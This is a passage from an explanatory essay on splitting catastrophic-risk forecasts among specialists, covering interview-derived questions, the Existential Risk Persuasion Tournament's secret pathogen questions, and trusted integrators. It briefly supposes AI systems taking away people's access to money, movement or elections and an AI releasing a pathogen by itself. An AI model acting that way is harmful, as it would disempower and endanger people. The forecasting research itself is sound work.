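A ban would change the estimate more than anything else in the table, but it is so unlikely that the first question is a better use of a specialist's time.

By a similar measure, the interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten from the websites. This is encouraging, but only eight forecasters rated the questions, and nobody yet knows whether people will change their minds as they predicted. The process also took more than 20 interviews and a great deal of writing, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

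The answers can depend heavily on wording. Experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems first took away many people's access to things like money, movement or elections. One reader expected such a warning to make governments act and perhaps lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that a group of concerned participants in another study, which included many of the same people, estimated a lower risk after warnings involving deaths or major damage. An integrator who asked only one version of the question could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

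### When the parts have to stay secret

All these arrangements assume that people may explain their answers to each other. That can be dangerous with biological risks, where a good reason for a high estimate might help an attacker. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters exchanged written reasons and tried to persuade each other. To avoid giving such help, the organisers left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the discussion, and collected those forecasts in separate surveys without reasons.

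The results were hard to interpret. Williams, who wrote them up with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the seven biological risk experts in the final survey gave a 1.01% chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.012%, about 80 times lower. But the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes they had been free to discuss, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons.

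Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for the routes, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. An assessor would check the arithmetic in the first case and add a sub-question in the second. Written reasons might have shown which explanation was right, but the organisers had deliberately not collected any for the overall risk. Without written reasons, an assessor couldn't tell which response was needed, even though nobody had split the question among specialists.

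### What an authorised integrator can repair

One solution is to let a few trusted people see everything. Specialists would write down their reasons for an authorised integrator, who would publish only the total and a general explanation. An integrator could have asked the seven experts which routes they had in mind. The integrator could also notice that two specialists define "attacker" differently, that both have counted the same cause, or that one has ignored the earlier steps in a chain.

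The integrator can often correct a question without revealing the secret. For example, a backup specialist can estimate how many careless firms have no usable backup without learning how the attacker got in. But if the danger depends on one unusual weakness, a follow-up question about that weakness would show the specialist where to look.

An integrator is less able to make up for the lack of conversation between specialists. A specialist may leave out a fact because it seems irrelevant to a narrow question, as with the kangaroo's stretchy pouch in the Scooby-Doo example. The integrator can't use a fact that nobody wrote down, and may not know enough about the subject to ask for it. Letting the two specialists whose parts meet talk to each other solves this, but more people then learn the secret. Ten parts make 45 possible pairs, so the integrator has to choose the few conversations that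 seem most worth the risk.

Secrecy also makes the integrator's mistakes harder to find. The SSHAC procedure depends on independent reviewers and documents detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. A secret assessment would need reviewers with the same access as the integrator, preferably from another organisation. Without them, the public would have to trust the total much as it would one analyst's direct estimate.

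It therefore helps to keep as little secret as possible. In the ransomware example, details of how attackers get past particular defences may be sensitive, but the number of attackers and the damage per attack usually are not. Specialists can discuss those figures openly, and the assessor can publish the list of sub-questions with the sensitive answers removed. Outsiders could then point out a missing route or an unlikely assumption, even though they could not check every number.
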